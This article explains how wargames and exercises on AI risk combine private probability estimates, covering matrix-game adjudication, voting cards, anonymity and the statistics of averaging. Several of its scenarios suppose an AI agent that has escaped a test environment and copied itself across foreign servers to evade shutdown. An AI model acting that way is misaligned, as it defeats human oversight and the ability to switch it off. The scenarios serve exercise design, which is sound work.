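# Blind aggregation of private probability estimates in wargames and exercises on AI risk

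## Matrix games and the ways their actions are decided

In a wargame, people play the parties to a conflict or crisis, make decisions on their behalf and face the consequences. Wargamers call the process of deciding those consequences adjudication. Blind aggregation of private probability estimates is one form of adjudication. Each participant privately estimates how likely an action is to succeed, the organisers combine the estimates into one probability, and a dice roll against that probability decides the outcome. Wargamers call this the estimative probability method, and it belongs to matrix games, a family of games with few fixed rules in which players argue for what they want to happen. Keeping the estimates private is meant to prevent participants from influencing each other's judgement, though whether it does so better than open discussion is an empirical question.

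Suppose that, in a game about an AI incident, an AI agent has escaped from a test environment and is running on rented servers in several countries. The player representing a national cyber agency announces that the agency will find and switch off every copy within forty-eight hours. She argues that the cloud companies already have an emergency line to the agency and that the agent's network traffic has a recognisable pattern. One opponent objects that some of the servers are in countries where the agency has no legal power, and another that the agent has had a whole day to copy itself elsewhere. All four points are sensible, and no rulebook has a table that gives the odds. The game cannot go on until the players know whether the shutdown worked, so they need an estimate of how likely it was to work and a way to decide who makes that estimate.

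### Actors, arguments and the facilitator

The fullest practical guide to matrix games is *Practical Advice on Matrix Games* (Mouat, 2020), by Tom Mouat, a British Army officer who has run them since 1988. The guide uses "actor" for each of the main roles, which may be a country, a hacking collective or even an earthquake. Players act for an actor, alone or as a team. In each turn, an actor makes an argument with three parts: something the actor wants to happen, the measurable effect it will have, and reasons why it should work. The other players may then offer reasons why it might not. A facilitator runs the game, keeps the reasons on each side in proportion, and applies the organisers' chosen method for deciding the outcome.

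Mouat holds that a sensible argument should succeed automatically if nobody challenges it, and that players should roll dice only when the reasons against it have established a risk of failure. The result of a successful argument stays true in the game until a later argument changes it. He recommends at least six turns, so that players have to deal with the consequences of their earlier actions, and no more than about half an hour per turn. With six actors, that leaves five minutes for each action, including the argument, which is why he gives so much weight to speed when he compares methods of adjudication.

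A tabletop exercise is a discussion-based rehearsal of a scenario, and it may have no method for deciding outcomes. The organisers commonly write the course of events beforehand and the participants discuss how they would respond, whereas in a matrix game the players' successful actions determine what happens. Organisers can still use a matrix game's way of judging an action for a single contested moment in a tabletop exercise.

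### Where matrix games came from

Chris Engle, a clinical social worker at Indiana University according to ShadowBox Training's *Matrix Games*, wanted wargames that ran on words instead of numbers. He outlined the idea in May 1988 in *The Nugget*, the journal of the British hobby group Wargame Developments, and developed it further in the July issue. Bob Cordery, who later edited the journal, gave this history on his blog, Wargaming Miscellany (2016), and Engle confirmed it in a comment. Engle (2026) also dates the invention to 1988. Course notes from OpAnalytics date it to the early 1990s, which better matches when the game spread. Engle published several booklets of rules and scenarios in 1992, and Cordery and others began showing the games to the wargaming public in January 1993.

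Matrix games had a referee from the beginning. In the July 1988 article, two players put forward opposed interpretations of an event and argued over which was better, and the referee decided only if they could not agree in a short time. By 1991 an argument consisted of an action, a result and three reasons, as it mostly still does. That year Cordery and Tim Price ran a game on the Peninsular War in which seven players had a pack of 54 cue cards to prompt their arguments. They found that the players could do without the cards after a couple of turns.

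Matrix games later gained professional users. The Game Crafter, which sells a construction kit for the games, lists the US Army War College, the Central Intelligence Agency and the British Foreign Office among them.

### Rigid and free adjudication

The question of who should judge the outcome of players' actions is much older than Engle's games. Nineteenth-century Prussian officers tried to write rigid rules for calculating the outcome of an engagement. *Changing DoD's Analysis Paradigm* (Hanley, 2017) recounts that methods relying on the game director's judgement gained ground as wargaming spread to other powers after the Prussian victories of 1866 and 1870.

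*Adjudication in Wargaming for Discovery* (Turnitsa, 2016) describes rigid, free, semi-rigid and open adjudication. In rigid adjudication, the game system, whether printed tables or a computer, decides the result. This is usually fast and needs no referee, but it can only handle situations that the designers foresaw. In free adjudication, referees decide the result using their own expertise. They can handle unforeseen situations and describe a success or failure in more useful terms than a casualty count, but they need a lot of time, and their opinions and biases directly affect the result. Semi-rigid adjudication gives referees a formal system and lets them depart from it, which takes even more work. In open adjudication, the participants discuss the outcome as a group, which takes up everyone's time.

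Turnitsa treats the matrix game as a variation on open adjudication, with a referee who listens to both sides, assigns a probability and has someone roll dice. In a version described by Engle and Hale-Evans, another player sets the threshold for each argument. Phil Dutré, a wargamer who commented on Cordery's history, had experimented with letting all the players vote. A question from another commenter, Ross Mac, shows why people look for alternatives to a referee. Cordery had said that properly historical arguments tend to do better at adjudication, and Mac asked whether that meant the most widely accepted version of history or the one the umpire supported. Cordery answered that a good umpire leaves room for imagination as long as the proposal is feasible, though this still leaves the umpire to decide what is feasible.

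### Five ways to settle an opposed argument

Mouat describes five methods for deciding an action's outcome when players have raised real reasons on both sides. The simplest is to let an umpire, or a small control group, decide what happens. An umpire can keep events in line with research or military doctrine, steer the game towards what the organisers want to teach, and help when the players know little about the subject. But the game can come to feel scripted, and Mouat warns that it may lose much of its value if players attribute the outcome to the umpire rather than to their own decisions.

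In the consensus method, the whole group, rather than a single judge, discusses an action until it agrees whether the action succeeds. Mouat calls this a nice idea, but even professionals can take a long time over it and may never agree. He finds it often easier and faster to agree on the probability of success and then roll dice. This variant is the method most similar to private estimates. Both produce a percentage from the whole group and test it with dice, but with private estimates people settle on their own figures before hearing anyone else's.

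An expert or panel of experts can also rule on whether an action succeeds or how likely it is to succeed. Mouat recommends this for technical fields such as cyber operations, provided that the experts can explain their reasons and say what would cause a failure. He would not use it to judge how groups respond to conflict, because he reads Kesten Green and Scott Armstrong's forecasting research as showing that role-play predicts such responses better than expert opinion. AI incidents raise both kinds of question. An engineer can judge whether the agency can recognise the escaped agent's traffic, but not whether a foreign government will let the agency switch off servers in that country.

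In the weighted-dice method, which Mouat calls weighted probabilities, a player throws two six-sided dice, and the action succeeds on a total of 7 or more. Each strong and credible reason in favour adds 1 to the total, and each strong and credible reason against subtracts 1. When the reasons are evenly balanced, the action succeeds on 21 of the 36 equally likely rolls, or 58.3 per cent of the time. Mouat accepts this "narrative bias" towards success because it helps the story along. For those who want a true 50 per cent, he suggests using one red and one green die to split the sevens between success and failure. Half of the six sevens then succeed, along with the 15 higher rolls, which makes 18 out of 36.

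| Reasons for minus reasons against | Unmodified total needed | Successful throws out of 36 | Chance of success |
|---|---|---|---|
| +3 | 4 or more | 33 | 91.7% |
| +2 | 5 or more | 30 | 83.3% |
| +1 | 6 or more | 26 | 72.2% |
| 0 | 7 or more | 21 | 58.3% |
| −1 | 8 or more | 15 | 41.7% |
| −2 | 9 or more | 10 | 27.8% |
| −3 | 10 or more | 6 | 16.7% |

Mouat used this method "all the time" for years. It is quick, anyone who has played games understands it at once, and it rewards players for arguing well. When a roll fails, the reasons already given against the action help explain why. He says its drawbacks are that it is slightly more complicated than asking an umpire, a group or an expert, and that some professional audiences are put off by dice because they associate them with children's games.

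A further difficulty is that the method leaves much of the judgement to the facilitator, who has to decide which reasons are strong and credible. As the table shows, these decisions can change the odds considerably. In the shutdown example there are two reasons for and two against, so the chance is 58.3 per cent. If the facilitator strikes out the point about recognisable traffic as weak, the chance drops to 41.7 per cent. If the facilitator strikes out the point about foreign servers instead, it rises to 72.2 per cent. One person's view of two sentences can therefore make a difference of about thirty percentage points. Mouat describes forming his own opinion of the reasons, adjusting it to the general feeling in the room, and then rolling the dice.

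Mouat's remaining method is estimative probability, in which each participant estimates the chance of success and the facilitator combines the answers. He adopted it because he thought the alternatives ignored what he regards as one of the main academic foundations of matrix games, the finding that a diverse group can estimate better than individuals if its members judge independently. He now recommends it at least for high-level policy games and for analytical games, whose purpose is to learn something about a problem. In such a game the estimates are also a result, since they record how the people in the room rated a course of action, and he thinks participants find the resulting probability easier to accept. He notes that players must step back from their roles and judge objectively, which is hard for someone absorbed in the story or determined to win. The method is also hard to combine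 with bonuses that players have earned earlier in the game, because adding 1 to a throw of two dice is not the same as adding ten points to a percentage.

Other methods are in current use besides these five. Professional Wargaming's *Dice, Risk & Adjudication*, a later set of Mouat's slides, lists combat results tables, a panel of military judges and "Senior Officer Present", though it does not comment on the last.

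### The adjudicator as a player

There is a case for taking the judgement away from one person even when that person is careful and fair. Downes-Martin (2013), in *Adjudication*, argued that the usual methods break down on novel strategic problems, for which there is little experience or data, and in games that explore a situation instead of teaching officers about a familiar one. His examples were information warfare and a regional nuclear conflict, and an unprecedented AI incident fits the description just as well. He attributed the failure mainly to designers assuming that adjudicators are impartial controllers, when they are really dominant players, and making the players' decisions the game's primary output.

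In the shutdown game, the umpire has more influence than any player. If the umpire rules that the agency found every copy of the agent, the next turn will probably be about blame and new laws. A ruling that three copies survived abroad makes the next turn a diplomatic emergency. The umpire's ruling on the agency's action therefore decides which of two quite different games everybody plays from then on, and the umpire will make another such choice at the next contested action.

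*War Gaming Research Forum Adjudication Approaches* (Burns, Berbrick and colleagues, 2022) reports a talk by Pete Pellegrino, who led adjudication in the US Naval War College's war gaming department. In one large game, players sent in an average of 683 separate orders per move, which the experts in the adjudication cell had to turn into a coherent account of events. Pellegrino observed that experts who judge freely still follow rules, but each expert has built those rules internally from personal experience, which varies a great deal. Players with different experience often conclude that the adjudicators do not know what they are doing. He doubted that anyone could really say how to repel twenty bombers from the sea, because nobody has done it often enough to know.

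Pellegrino nevertheless concluded, in tension with Downes-Martin, that anyone who concentrates on the adjudicated result rather than the players' decisions is paying attention to the wrong thing. Jeremy Sepinsky of CNA, an American research organisation, gave the same forum a related reason not to worry too much about precise results. He thought the largest error in a wargame comes from people's inability to predict their own future decisions, so better models of combat do little to make the story more accurate. Both have a point about the first move, but from the second move on, players are deciding in a situation that earlier rulings have created, so a study of their decisions is partly a study of the adjudicator's opinions.

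If the adjudicator is a player, sharing the judgement among the participants reduces that player's influence. An umpire who overestimates the chance of the shutdown by 24 percentage points raises the chance used in the game by 24 points. If the same person is one of twelve participants whose estimates the facilitator averages, the error raises it by two points. Averaging helps only to the extent that the other eleven don't make the same mistake, and people with similar careers may well make it.

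Sharing the decision among everyone in the room does not make it neutral either. Professional Wargaming advises against letting a game's sponsor and key stakeholders adjudicate, but when everyone gives an estimate, a sponsor who plays becomes one of the adjudicators. The people playing the actors also have stakes in the outcome. The facilitator keeps a good deal of influence too, because he or she still has to word the action, decide which objections deserve a hearing and judge when an argument is so compelling that no dice roll is needed.

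## How private estimates are collected, and what is hidden from whom

In the estimative probability method, participants give their estimates privately after arguing openly with each other. How private the estimates are depends on small choices by the organisers, such as whether participants show their cards to the whole table and whether anyone writes down names.

### From the argument to the dice

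Mouat's procedure runs as follows:

1. The players argue for and against the action, as in any matrix game.
2. The facilitator closes the argument. Each participant has a personal set of cards with a probability on each, and picks one without talking to anybody.
3. Everyone shows the chosen card to the facilitator at the same moment.
4. The facilitator combines the cards into one probability, usually by taking the most common value or the middle one.
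5. If an estimate is far from the rest, the group discusses it quickly.
6. A player rolls dice against the combined probability.

Mouat compares the argument stage to a court of law, where each side speaks in turn and may interrupt only on a point of provable fact or procedure. He keeps it short because he thinks long discussions let the loudest people shape everyone's opinion. His support for this firm rule is weak, since he relies on Harri Oinas-Kukkonen, who only conjectured, based on James Surowiecki's popular book about the wisdom of crowds, that too much communication can make a group less intelligent.

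A participant who asks for clarification of exactly what an action involves may be reopening the argument. Mouat's test for whether to answer is to look around the room and carry on unless somebody else needs the answer too. He still wants everyone to be clear about the action's measurable effect, since people who imagine different outcomes would be estimating different things.

The facilitator can also use the cards to end an argument that has gone on too long. Mouat warns that players may lose faith in the game if the facilitator imposes a ruling while they are still arguing. He suggests instead appealing to their professionalism and asking for a vote with the cards.

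Mouat wants everyone present to estimate, including people who do not play an actor. He also allows a team to submit one card between them. This saves time, but the team must first agree on a number in open discussion, and its leader may have chosen the number. If five teams of four each show one card, the facilitator sees five numbers but does not learn how far the twenty people disagree.

In the last step, Mouat likes to hand the dice to the acting player and ask whether they are content with the risk. A player who isn't can use the turn to prepare and try the action later with better odds. The combined estimate therefore informs the player's decision to roll as well as deciding the outcome.

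### Cards, words and dice

*Thumb on the scale* (Epstein, 2026), a preprint about AI systems as judges that has not been peer reviewed, describes the 2023 version of Mouat's guide. The cards in the guide run from 10 to 90 per cent. Mouat recommends the median for groups of fewer than about twenty, so that one extreme card has little effect. He also has the organisers record the spread of the estimates, because disagreement is a finding in an analytical game.

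The Game Crafter's *MaGCK Deck 1* (2017) also has cards for 0 and 100 per cent. The company sells it as a supplement to the Matrix Game Construction Kit. Brynen, Mouat and Fisher's *MaGCK* lists tokens, stickers, tracking mats and dice for the kit. The deck has seven cards for each of its seven values, so seven people can each hold a full set.

Mouat prefers two six-sided dice to percentage dice because people who don't play games find six-sided dice easier to understand. He converts each of five card values into a total that the player must reach. The table lists his targets beside the deck's labels and the true chance of reaching each target.

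| Card | Label in the seven-value deck | Total needed on two dice | True chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | impossible | no roll | 0% |
| 10% | almost certainly not | 11 or more | 8.3% |
| 30% | probably not | 9 or more | 27.8% |
| 50% | probable | 7 or more, with half of the sevens failing | 50% |
| 70% | very likely | 6 or more | 72.2% |
| 90% | almost certain | 4 or more | 91.7% |
| 100% | certain | no roll | 100% |

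The conversion is off by at most 2.2 percentage points, which hardly matters when the cards are up to twenty points apart. But it requires the combined estimate to be one of the card values, so a facilitator who arrives at 57 per cent has to round it or use percentage dice.

Having only a few values speeds up the vote. The rules of Professional Wargaming's *Kazhdyy Gorod*, an introductory matrix game about unrest in a fictional former Soviet city, suggest the same seven values for percentage dice, because people decide faster when they aren't arguing about single percentage points. But voters sometimes have to round their estimates. Someone who believes an action has a 60 per cent chance must show 50 or 70, which is ten points off.

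The cards are less suited to rare events. Suppose a participant thinks an AI agent has a 1 per cent chance of copying itself out of a secure data centre. With the five-value cards she has to show 10 per cent, which is ten times her estimate. The seven-value deck lets her choose 0 instead, but that means the escape is impossible. If organisers expect actions this unlikely, they can add a card for 1 or 2 per cent or let people write their own number on a slip of paper.

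The estimative method's cards also have no "I don't know" option, so a person with no opinion still has to show a number, and 50 is the natural choice. The facilitator can't tell that person apart from someone who knows the subject well and thinks the odds are even. Mouat provides a "not sure" card for voting without dice. When an action wins a narrow majority, he takes many unsure votes to mean that nobody cares much about the result, and few to suggest that the action is divisive and could provoke a backlash. Epstein added a "not sure" answer to his version of the estimative method, in which a panel of four AI systems makes the estimates.

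The words on the cards are more troublesome than the numbers. The Game Crafter says that the labels reflect terms in common use among intelligence agencies, but the label for 50 per cent is "probable", which few people would call a coin toss. The scale is also lopsided. If an action has a 70 per cent chance of success and so a 30 per cent chance of failure, a player who follows the labels would say that it will "very likely" succeed and "probably not" fail. Both phrases describe the same odds, but the first sounds much more confident.

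Better words are hard to find. According to Professional Wargaming's slides on dice, there is no adjective that most people take to mean a 30 per cent chance. Juanchich, Sirota and Teigen, in *People prefer to predict middle, most likely quantitative outcomes*, consider even "certain" appropriate for probabilities from around 90 to 100 per cent, which covers both of the top two cards. People may not notice that they disagree, because probability words sound precise. The worksheet *How to make better decisions* has each team member write down the percentage they mean by terms such as "real possibility", to show the team how much their answers differ. A game's organisers can avoid the problem more easily by printing only numbers on the cards.

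Mouat notes that people perceive "a 70% chance of success" differently from "a 30% chance of failure", though they are mathematically the same. He advises facilitators always to announce the chance of success, followed by the roll the player needs, such as 70 or less on percentage dice.

### An order to open the logs

Suppose seven people are playing out the aftermath of an AI incident. The player representing the regulator orders a laboratory to open its logs so that inspectors can see within a week what one of its AI agents did. She argues that the laboratory could lose its licence if it refuses, and that its director has publicly promised to cooperate. Others object that the laboratory's lawyers can ask a court to delay the order, and that the logs contain customers' confidential data. All seven choose a card in silence and then show 10, 30, 50, 70, 70, 70 and 90.

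The facilitator sorts the cards and takes the fourth, which is the median. It is 70, which is also the most common value. The group then spends a minute discussing the two extremes. The participant who showed 10 has worked at a similar company and suspects that the laboratory deletes its logs after thirty days. The regulator's player, who showed 90, doubts that any company would defy a regulator so soon after an incident. She rolls percentage dice and gets 62, which is below 70, so the laboratory opens its logs. If the facilitator had used the mean, 55.7 per cent, the same roll would have failed.

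The remark about deleted logs came too late to affect the odds. Mouat describes no second vote after the discussion of outliers, so the one participant with relevant inside knowledge had the same weight as everyone else, and the median would have been the same whether he showed 10 or 50. The organisers can still use his remark by finding out how long real laboratories keep their logs. It would also have given the group a ready explanation if the roll had failed. To let such knowledge change the odds, the facilitator would have to ask for new cards after the discussion, when everyone had already seen the others' first answers.

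### Five meanings of "blind"

Organisers who call a vote blind may mean any of five things, and a vote that is blind in one sense can be completely open in another.

Under the strictest meaning, participants read a description of the action and choose a number before anyone discusses it. This prevents confident or senior speakers from swaying the estimates, but it also prevents participants from learning what others know. In the example, someone who had never heard of the director's public promise could not take it into account.

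A looser rule allows open argument and forbids talk only between the argument and the estimate. It prevents a senior official from saying "fifty-fifty at best" just as everyone reaches for a card, but the official can still say it during the argument, and everyone then hears a number before estimating. In Epstein's version, each player states the odds of success along with the reasons, so every member of the AI panel sees the player's figure before making an estimate, although none sees another member's. To keep such figures out of the argument, a facilitator can ask players not to give percentages.

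In a simultaneous reveal, everyone shows their estimate at the same moment, so nobody can copy. Everyone can then see who gave which estimate, however. A junior official who knows that her head of department will see her estimate within seconds may choose one she won't have to defend.

Anonymity means participants can't tell who gave which estimate. The facilitator can arrange this in an ordinary meeting room by collecting the cards face down and shuffling them before reading them out. It works less well after an open argument, because people will guess that the lowest estimate came from whoever objected most strongly.

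With aggregate-only feedback, participants see the combined figure but none of the individual estimates. This is most useful when the same people will vote again. A game of six turns with six actors may involve dozens of votes, and people who see every individual estimate soon learn who tends to be optimistic. Someone who has been the odd one out several times may start to predict the others' estimates instead of the outcome. Earlier votes can therefore affect later ones even when each vote is silent and simultaneous.

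Mouat's method is blind in two of these senses: after hearing an open argument, participants do not talk before making their estimates, and they all reveal their cards at once. He does not promise anonymity, which would fit poorly with his discussion of outliers, because the person who gave an extreme estimate is best placed to explain it. He also does not limit participants to seeing the combined figure. They show their cards to the facilitator, but when seven people hold up cards around a table, everybody can see them.

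The facilitator sees all the cards, and in an analytical game the organisers may keep them for a report. That matters to people speaking about their own employer. An engineer may be willing to tell six colleagues that his laboratory has a 10 per cent chance of producing its logs on time, but unwilling to have a regulator read that figure next to his name. The organisers can record a code number instead of a name, which still lets an analyst follow one person's estimates through the game. But if the code also gives the person's role, and only one engineer took part, it does little to hide his identity.

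### Other ways of collecting the estimates

Outside wargaming, people have combined these protections in several other ways. In the Delphi method, a panel of experts, who need never meet, answers a set of questions anonymously, receives a summary of the answers and then answers again. A study co-authored by Epstein used this method to find out what makes a good crisis exercise. Over three rounds, 16 experts reached consensus on 29 of 40 features.

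In the nominal group technique, people meet as a group, but each person first writes down ideas alone and in silence. They take turns reading their ideas out, discuss them to make sure everyone understands them, and then rate or rank them in private. The technique suits questions with many possible answers, such as which failures an AI laboratory should prepare for, but the facilitator of a matrix game usually needs only one number about one action.

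The IDEA protocol (investigate, discuss, estimate, aggregate) comes closer to what the game needs. Experts look into a question and each give a private first estimate. They then see one another's estimates, usually without names, discuss why they differ, and each give a private second estimate. The organisers combine the second set. An expert who knew about deleted logs could tell the others about them before they settled on their final numbers.

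Planning poker looks the most like Mouat's method. Software teams use it to estimate how much effort a task will take. After a short discussion of the task, each member picks a numbered card, and they all turn their cards over together. The people with the highest and lowest cards explain their estimates, and the team votes again, usually until the numbers are close. The estimates are not anonymous, and the repeated votes put some pressure on anyone who differs from the rest to change their estimate.

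Besides the vote with a "not sure" card, Mouat describes two other voting methods that need no dice. One is a show of hands, in which participants vote on whether they support the argument and the majority decides. He wants everyone to vote at the same time if possible, but also wants the most senior people to vote last so that they don't influence their subordinates. These instructions conflict, so the facilitator has to choose. If the seniors vote last, juniors can't copy them but can still copy one another, and the seniors can see how everybody else voted. A show of hands also gives less information than the cards, since someone who thinks the action has a 55 per cent chance and someone who thinks it has a 95 per cent chance both vote yes.

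The remaining method uses phones or electronic clickers. Participants can rate an action on a five-point scale or pick the likeliest of several outcomes, and the software counts the votes. He says some part of the system has failed every time he has used one in a real game, and he was glad to have a box of cards with him. If the screen shows a running count while people are still voting, late voters can follow the early ones, which makes the poll no more private than a show of hands.

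| Procedure | Talk before the first answer | When others' answers become visible | Can participants tell who gave which answer? | Second answer after feedback |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Show of hands, seniors last | Open argument | During the vote | Yes | No |
| Estimative probability cards | Open argument, then silence | All at once | Usually | No |
| Phone polling | Open argument in a matrix game | At the end, if the screen hides the running count | Depends on the settings | Optional |
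| Delphi method | None among the panel | In a summary between rounds | No | Yes, often more than once |
| Nominal group technique | None; people write alone | Ideas in turn, ratings as totals | Ideas yes, ratings usually no | Private ratings follow the discussion |
| IDEA protocol | Little or none | After the first round | Usually not | Yes |
| Planning poker | Short discussion of the task | All at once | Yes | Yes, until the cards are close |

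Matrix games rarely leave time for two rounds of estimates on every action, because each action gets about five minutes and a discussion followed by a second vote could easily use all of it. Organisers can save the second round for two or three actions that will shape the rest of the game.

If organisers do hold a discussion, they should keep the participants' first answers. Jones's *Expressing Uncertainty*, a set of slides for wargamers, includes an exercise taken from the statistician David Spiegelhalter. Participants write down answers to three quiz questions, with a score from 5 to 10 for how certain they are. They then join one to three people nearby and agree on a set of answers and probabilities, while keeping the originals. Afterwards Jones asks whether they did better alone or together, and whether the group followed the outlier or the dominant view. Unlike quiz questions, most actions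 in a matrix game have no correct answer, so organisers can't check which set of estimates was more accurate. They can still see how far people moved during the discussion and whose estimate they moved towards.

### What an average gives away

An average can reveal individual estimates even when the organisers keep them hidden. Suppose three people vote by phone, choosing from 10, 30, 50, 70 and 90, and the screen shows only the mean. One of them chose 50 and sees a mean of 30. The three estimates must add up to 90, so the other two add up to 40 and must be 10 and 30. She doesn't know who chose which, but she can make a good guess if one of the other two people argued against the action a moment ago.

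She would also learn both of the others' values from a mean of 23.3, 70 or 76.7. She would learn much less from a mean of 50, because the other two could have chosen 10 and 90, chosen 30 and 70, or both chosen 50. A median usually reveals less than a mean. If she chose 50 and the median is 30, one of the others chose 30 and the other chose 10 or 30. She still learns that both were more pessimistic than she was.

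With more voters, there are usually too many possible combinations to work out anyone's estimate. But if the lowest card is 10 and the mean is 10, everybody chose 10, however large the group. Six of seven voters can also calculate the seventh person's estimate from the mean if they share their own estimates with each other.

Showing the averages of two groups that differ by one person can reveal that person's estimate. Suppose the seven participants in the regulator example had voted by phone, and the screen shows the mean of their estimates, 55.7 per cent. Someone points out that the regulator's player has an interest in the result, so the facilitator also shows the mean without her estimate, which is 50 per cent. Seven estimates with a mean of 55.7 add up to 390, and six with a mean of 50 add up to 300, so the other participants can work out that her estimate was 90 per cent.

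In a very small group, the facilitator can protect the estimates by also keeping the combined figure secret. The facilitator rolls the dice out of sight and announces only whether the action succeeded. The acting player then can't decide whether to accept the risk, and the others have to trust a number they haven't seen.

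## Turning many estimates into one number

Combining estimates improves on individual judgement only if the participants know different things and make different mistakes. In the regulator example, one participant suspected that the laboratory deletes its logs after thirty days. A lawyer might know how readily courts delay such orders, and a former official might know how often companies defy a regulator. If their errors are unrelated, some estimates will be too optimistic and others too pessimistic, and averaging them will cancel part of the error.

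Mouat relies on four conditions for a wise crowd, which he takes from Surowiecki's book:

- **Diversity of opinion:** each person has some private information, even if it is only an eccentric reading of the known facts.
- **Independence:** people do not take their opinions from those around them.
- **Decentralisation:** people can specialise and draw on local knowledge.
- **Aggregation:** some mechanism turns the private judgements into a collective decision.

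The cards and a rule for combining them provide the aggregation. Diversity and decentralisation depend on whom the organisers invite, and Mouat warns that a mix of ethnicities and genders is not enough if everyone thinks alike. Independence is harder because the participants have all read the same briefing and heard the same argument. Silence before the vote stops them from copying each other's numbers, but a briefing that is wrong about the law will mislead them all in the same direction.

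The case for averaging estimates in a matrix game rests on reasoning about errors that the organisers never observe, because nobody can check whether a fictional laboratory would have obeyed a fictional regulator. Surowiecki's opening example is different because the crowd at a county fair was guessing the weight of an ox, which somebody could check on a scale.

### The arithmetic of averaging

Suppose the laboratory's true chance of opening its logs is 60 per cent. The seven participants estimated 10, 30, 50, 70, 70, 70 and 90, so each of them is between 10 and 50 points off. Their mean, 55.7, is only 4.3 points off. The improvement follows from an identity that holds for any set of estimates and any true value:

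squared error of the mean = average squared error of the individuals − variance of the estimates

The variance is the average squared distance between the estimates and their mean. The identity follows from splitting each person's error into the distance from the estimate to the mean and the distance from the mean to the truth. Squaring the sum produces a cross term, but the cross terms add up to zero over the whole group because the estimates' distances above and below their mean balance. In the example, the average squared error is 671.43 and the variance is 653.06. The difference is 18.37, whose square root is 4.3.

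Since a variance cannot be negative, the squared error of the mean is never larger than the participants' average squared error, but it can easily be larger than the best participant's. If the true chance were 95 per cent, the mean would be 39.3 points off and four of the seven people would have been closer, though the facilitator could not have known which four without a record of their past accuracy.

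Two groups can disagree equally and still differ greatly in accuracy, so the identity does not imply that disagreement makes a group accurate. Suppose the true chance is again 60 per cent, but the regulator's player gives 10 per cent instead of 90. The variance happens to stay at 653.06, but the average squared error rises to 900, and the mean is now 15.7 points off instead of 4.3.

### Errors that people share

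How much a larger group would help depends on how far people's errors go together. Suppose each person's estimate has a random error with a standard deviation of s points, and the errors of any two people have a correlation of r. If r is 0, their errors are unrelated; if r is 1, everyone makes the same error. The variance of the mean of n estimates is then:

s²(r + (1 − r)/n)

The formula comes from adding n variances of s² to n(n − 1) covariances of rs² and dividing the total by n². As the group grows, (1 − r)/n shrinks towards zero but r does not change. The table shows the standard error of the mean, the square root of this variance, when s is 20 points.

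| People | r = 0 | r = 0.2 | r = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20.0 | 20.0 | 20.0 |
| 3 | 11.5 | 13.7 | 16.3 |
| 7 | 7.6 | 11.2 | 15.1 |
| 20 | 4.5 | 9.8 | 14.5 |
| 100 | 2.0 | 9.1 | 14.2 |
| Unlimited | 0 | 8.9 | 14.1 |

Averaging seven people's estimates reduces the standard error from 20 points to 7.6 if their errors are independent. If their errors have a correlation of 0.5, the standard error falls only to 15.1, the same as averaging 1.75 independent estimates. Adding 93 more people with equally correlated errors would lower it by less than one further point. Organisers in this situation would do better to replace a few participants with people who have different training and sources.

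The formula also assumes that the estimates share no common error. Suppose everyone in the room has worked for a government and overestimates a company's willingness to obey by 15 points. Each estimate is then the true chance, plus 15, plus a personal error, and averaging reduces only the personal error. With seven people whose personal errors are independent, the typical error of the mean is the square root of 15² + 7.6², or 16.8 points. With seven thousand people it would still be 15. Nobody could detect the shared error by comparing the cards, because adding 15 points to every estimate leaves the differences between them unchanged.

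### Mean, median and mode

In the regulator example, the median and the mode (the most common value) are both 70, but the mean is 55.7. Using the mean instead changes the outcome whenever the roll is between 56 and 70, which is fifteen rolls in a hundred. Organisers should therefore choose the rule before the first vote, because a facilitator who chooses it after seeing the cards takes back some of the power that the vote was supposed to share out.

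One person's influence is most predictable with the mean. With cards from 10 to 90, one person can move the mean by at most 80 points divided by the size of the group, which is 26.7 points in a group of three and 4 points in a group of twenty. If the participant who showed 10 had shown 90, the mean would have risen by 80/7, or 11.4 points, to 67.1, while the median would have stayed at 70.

The median limits the effect of an extreme card, but someone near the middle can sometimes move it a long way. If three people show 30 and three show 70, the seventh person can set the median at 30 or 70, while the same choice moves the mean by only 5.7 points. The mode can move even further. If six people show 10, 10, 50, 70, 70 and 90, the seventh can make the mode 10 or 70 by showing that number, and any other card leaves a tie.

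The median also lacks the mean's guarantee of being at least as accurate as the average participant. Suppose four people estimate 70 per cent, three estimate 10 per cent, and the true chance is 10 per cent. The average participant and the mean are both off by 34.3 points, but the median is off by 60.

Whether the median or the mean is better depends on why people give extreme estimates. The median isn't affected by how extreme those estimates are. This helps if the people giving them have misunderstood the action or want to swing the result, but it loses information if they know something the others don't. If everyone's errors are independent and normally distributed, the mean is more precise, and in a large group the median's standard error is about 25 per cent larger than the mean's.

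The fairgoers' guesses of an ox's weight that Francis Galton published in 1907 show the same trade-off. The median he reported was 9 pounds off. The mean, which he calculated after a reader's letter, was 1 pound off. He still preferred the median because he thought it more democratic, comparable to a majority vote. His reason was fairness rather than accuracy, and it may matter to a facilitator who needs players to accept the result.

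Mouat advises using the median in groups of fewer than about twenty in version 15 of his guide, according to Epstein. In version 13 he permitted the mean but preferred the mode or the median because they are quicker and spare everyone the arithmetic. Limiting the effect of an extreme card is a stronger reason, since adding up seven cards takes only a few seconds but one such card can move their mean by more than ten points. The threshold of twenty is sensible because one card can then move the mean by no more than four points.

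Epstein notes that Acharya and colleagues, who study panels of AI judges, also chose a form of median, because a single malfunctioning judge can pull a mean arbitrarily far. In a matrix game, cards limit how far one estimate can pull the mean, but it can still distort the result in a small group.

Epstein's panel shows that organisers also need to decide which quantity to combine. Each AI judge set the total that a player needed on a twenty-sided die and a bonus to add to the roll. For one action, the judges set totals of 14, 11, 17 and 12 with bonuses of 3, 3, 9 and 6, which gave the player chances of 50, 65, 65 and 75 per cent. The totals of 11 and 17 meant the same chance because the bonuses differed. Epstein first took separate medians of the totals and the bonuses, then found that this gave a different target from the median of the chances for 307 of 378 actions, by about two points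 on the die on average. Human participants avoid the problem if each of them gives a single chance of success that already includes any bonus.

### Averaging odds instead of percentages

Averaging percentages treats a move from 1 to 2 per cent the same as a move from 50 to 51, although the first doubles the chance of an event and a participant may need strong evidence to make it. Averaging log-odds gives the first move more weight. The odds of an event are its probability divided by the probability that it won't happen, so a 70 per cent chance means odds of 7 to 3. The facilitator takes the logarithm of each person's odds, averages the logarithms and converts the result back into a percentage.

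Eric Neyman's thesis, *Algorithmic Bayesian Epistemology* (2024), gives the example of a monster hiding under one of three beds. One expert looks under bed 1, another looks under bed 2, and neither sees a monster. Each gives the bed they checked a 0.04 per cent chance and splits the rest equally between the other two. Together, their observations almost prove that the monster is under bed 3, but the mean of their estimates for bed 3 is only 49.98 per cent. Averaging the logarithms of their estimates and rescaling the results to add up to 100 per cent, which extends the same method to three outcomes, gives 94.6 per cent.

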